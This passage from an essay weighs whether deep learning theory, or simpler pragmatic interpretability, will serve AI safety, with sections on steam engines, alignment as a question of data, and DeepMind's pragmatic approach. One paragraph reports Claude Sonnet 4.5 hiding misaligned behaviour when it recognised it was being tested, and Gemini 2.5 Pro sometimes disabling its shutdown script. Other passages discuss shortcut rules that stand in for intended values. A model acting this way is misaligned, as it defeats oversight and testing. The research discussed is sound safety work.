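A theorem stays true when engineers change the architecture, but it may no longer describe the networks they use. Kernel-regime theory, for example, is still correct, although large networks mostly operate outside that regime. For an ideal learner, the third step therefore guarantees only that the ideal stays the same. Each new design must be checked separately to see whether it comes close to that ideal.

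Riechers and colleagues found the same belief-state geometry in transformers and three kinds of recurrent network, but *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, 2025) reports larger differences between architectures on tasks with known Bayesian answers. Transformers could accumulate evidence, update a belief as the hidden state changed, and retrieve a stored item by its content. Mamba did the first two but struggled with retrieval. LSTMs could only accumulate evidence about things that stay fixed, and plain feedforward networks could do none of the three.

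The two results conflict for LSTMs, because the sources that Riechers and colleagues used have changing hidden states. Differences in tasks or training may explain the conflict. Either way, someone who wants to know how a new architecture handles beliefs has to train it and examine the result. The theory makes that experiment much easier because it specifies the right answer.

### Steam engines, scope and content

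Hoogland compares AI today with the steam engine in the early 1800s, which inventors had improved by tinkering. In 1817 a boiler explosion on a steam packet at Norwich killed ten people, and a parliamentary committee investigated. It recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves, and testing boilers under pressure. Thermodynamics followed decades later and explained what the engines were doing. Hoogland argues that AI needs a similar science because AI systems are entering conditions nobody has experience with.

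The comparison supports theory in the long run, but by Hoogland's own account the first safety measures came from practical experience. It also illustrates the trade-off between scope and content. Thermodynamics says that no engine running between a hot temperature $T_h$ and a cold temperature $T_c$ can turn more than this share of its heat into work:

$$1-\frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

For steam at 450 kelvin and surroundings at 300, the limit is one third. This holds for every engine anyone will ever build, and it tells engineers to aim for hotter steam. It doesn't tell them when the boiler will burst. For a thin-walled cylindrical boiler, that happens at a pressure of about

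$$p=\frac{\sigma t}{r}$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the metal, $t$ the thickness of the wall and $r$ the radius. This formula covers boilers of many designs too, but it gives a definite answer for a particular boiler once someone has measured three numbers. A boiler with twice the radius needs a wall twice as thick.

The agnostic results that guide practice today mostly resemble the boiler formula. A scaling law has the same form for many architectures, and developers make it specific by fitting its coefficients. μP reduces to a few multipliers. Simon and colleagues call such results "local theories". Their examples include scaling laws, rules for setting hyperparameters (such as the learning rate), new optimizers, and methods that use the neural tangent kernel to trace a model's behavior to its training data. None of these explains a whole language model. Simon and colleagues also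 concede that theory still plays little role in everyday deep learning practice, and scaling laws began as empirical fits. The list is therefore better evidence that simple general rules are useful than that deep explanations are.

The finding that language models represent belief states is harder to act on, because knowing that the beliefs are there does not provide a general tool for reading them. Balcells and colleagues found that a probe trained on one version of a source could read a model's beliefs about similar versions but did poorly on dissimilar ones.

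The record in safety work is similar. Barez and colleagues list promising methods for six safety applications, such as monitoring a model for lies and removing outdated facts. They recommend scaling-law analysis, among other methods, to shape what a model learns in training. They also recommend training-time interventions, a broad category that would include patterning. Their list does not include the learning coefficient or belief states. Patterning is the closest singular learning theory has come to a practical tool, and its published tests used small transformers.

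### Does alignment need a theory of data?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think that safety will eventually require more than simple rules. They define alignment as making sure that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants. Developers pursue this by fine-tuning on good examples, by rewarding answers that people prefer, or by training on a written list of principles. The researchers argue that all these methods work by changing the data. The data determine the network's internal structure, and that structure determines what the network does in new situations. Two networks can do equally well on every test and still behave differently after release, so besides testing, developers need to understand how data produce structure.

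They use the free energy formula to describe one way alignment could fail. Human values are complicated, and a network might find a simpler rule that gives the desired behavior in nearly all training cases. With limited data, the formula can favor that rule over the intended behavior. Elliott and colleagues make the same point about their mouse agent, which would have gone to the corner instead of looking for the cheese if they had stopped training before the last stage.

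Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that trial and error will suffice. They reply that safety came to depend on theory when people pushed machines such as steam engines and nuclear reactors into extreme conditions. The second is that a deep understanding is impossible. They reply that interpretability has already found meaningful structure in large models, but they admit that safety may require more understanding than we can achieve.

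Their argument is a strong case against relying on tests alone, but a weaker one for the claim that the missing knowledge has to be general. Someone who could inspect one finished model well enough to tell the intended rule from the shortcut would not need a theory of how data produce either. A general theory would be more useful for choosing the data.

### Objections to theory of any kind

Simon and colleagues reply to several broader doubts. They don't think decades of work without a theory of deep learning show that none exists, because the successes worth explaining are recent, many more people now work on the problem, and major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. They answer the complaint that a microscopic theory misses a model's high-level behavior by saying that deep learning needs a psychology as well as a physics and a biology. Others say that we need a theory of data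 instead of a theory of networks, but Simon and colleagues think we need both, because structure in the data matters only if a network can learn it.

The objection that "AI will understand itself before we do" applies to every kind of human research on neural networks. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful and will become more so, that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that safety will require some human oversight, which is easier with a theory people can follow.

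The second reply is a forecast about AI, and it could turn out to be wrong quite soon. The third reply holds even if that forecast is wrong. If an AI system discovered the theory of deep learning, people would still need to understand the theory well enough to check the system's statements about itself, so they have a reason to want a readable theory, whoever finds it.

### The pragmatic alternative

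Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain why their team at Google DeepMind dropped the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. They now choose a safety problem, find a task on current models that measures progress, and try the simplest methods first, and they recommend this approach.

Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behavior in existing tests had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognizing that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that represented this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent years, did no better than this simple subtraction. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its tasks.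 The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated clearly that shutdown did, the model always complied.

Nanda and colleagues expect the first really dangerous systems to resemble current language models if they arrive soon. They grant that people who expect something very different may find foundational science more robust, but add that "figuring out what will transfer seems hard". They suggest favoring topics that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures, such as superposition. They are also open to theory, writing that if singular learning theory produces "a complex method that verifiably works", "that is fantastic". They would like some researchers to do basic science, but think the field already does too much of it because researchers enjoy it.

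One commenter on their post objected that this way of choosing projects would have ruled out the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what use their theories would have. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from small improvements. Both could be right, because the disagreement is partly about how much time there is. Nanda and colleagues give most weight to the next few years, and a long-term theory is less useful to someone who expects the critical decisions to be made before it is ready.

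Simple methods may also last longer than this debate suggests. Subtracting a direction can be tried on any network with internal activations, and researchers can read the reasoning of any model that writes it out. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have adapted this kind of steering to Mamba and other recurrent models, with varying success. A method can be architecture-agnostic without a theory behind it, but then only further tests can show where it will fail.
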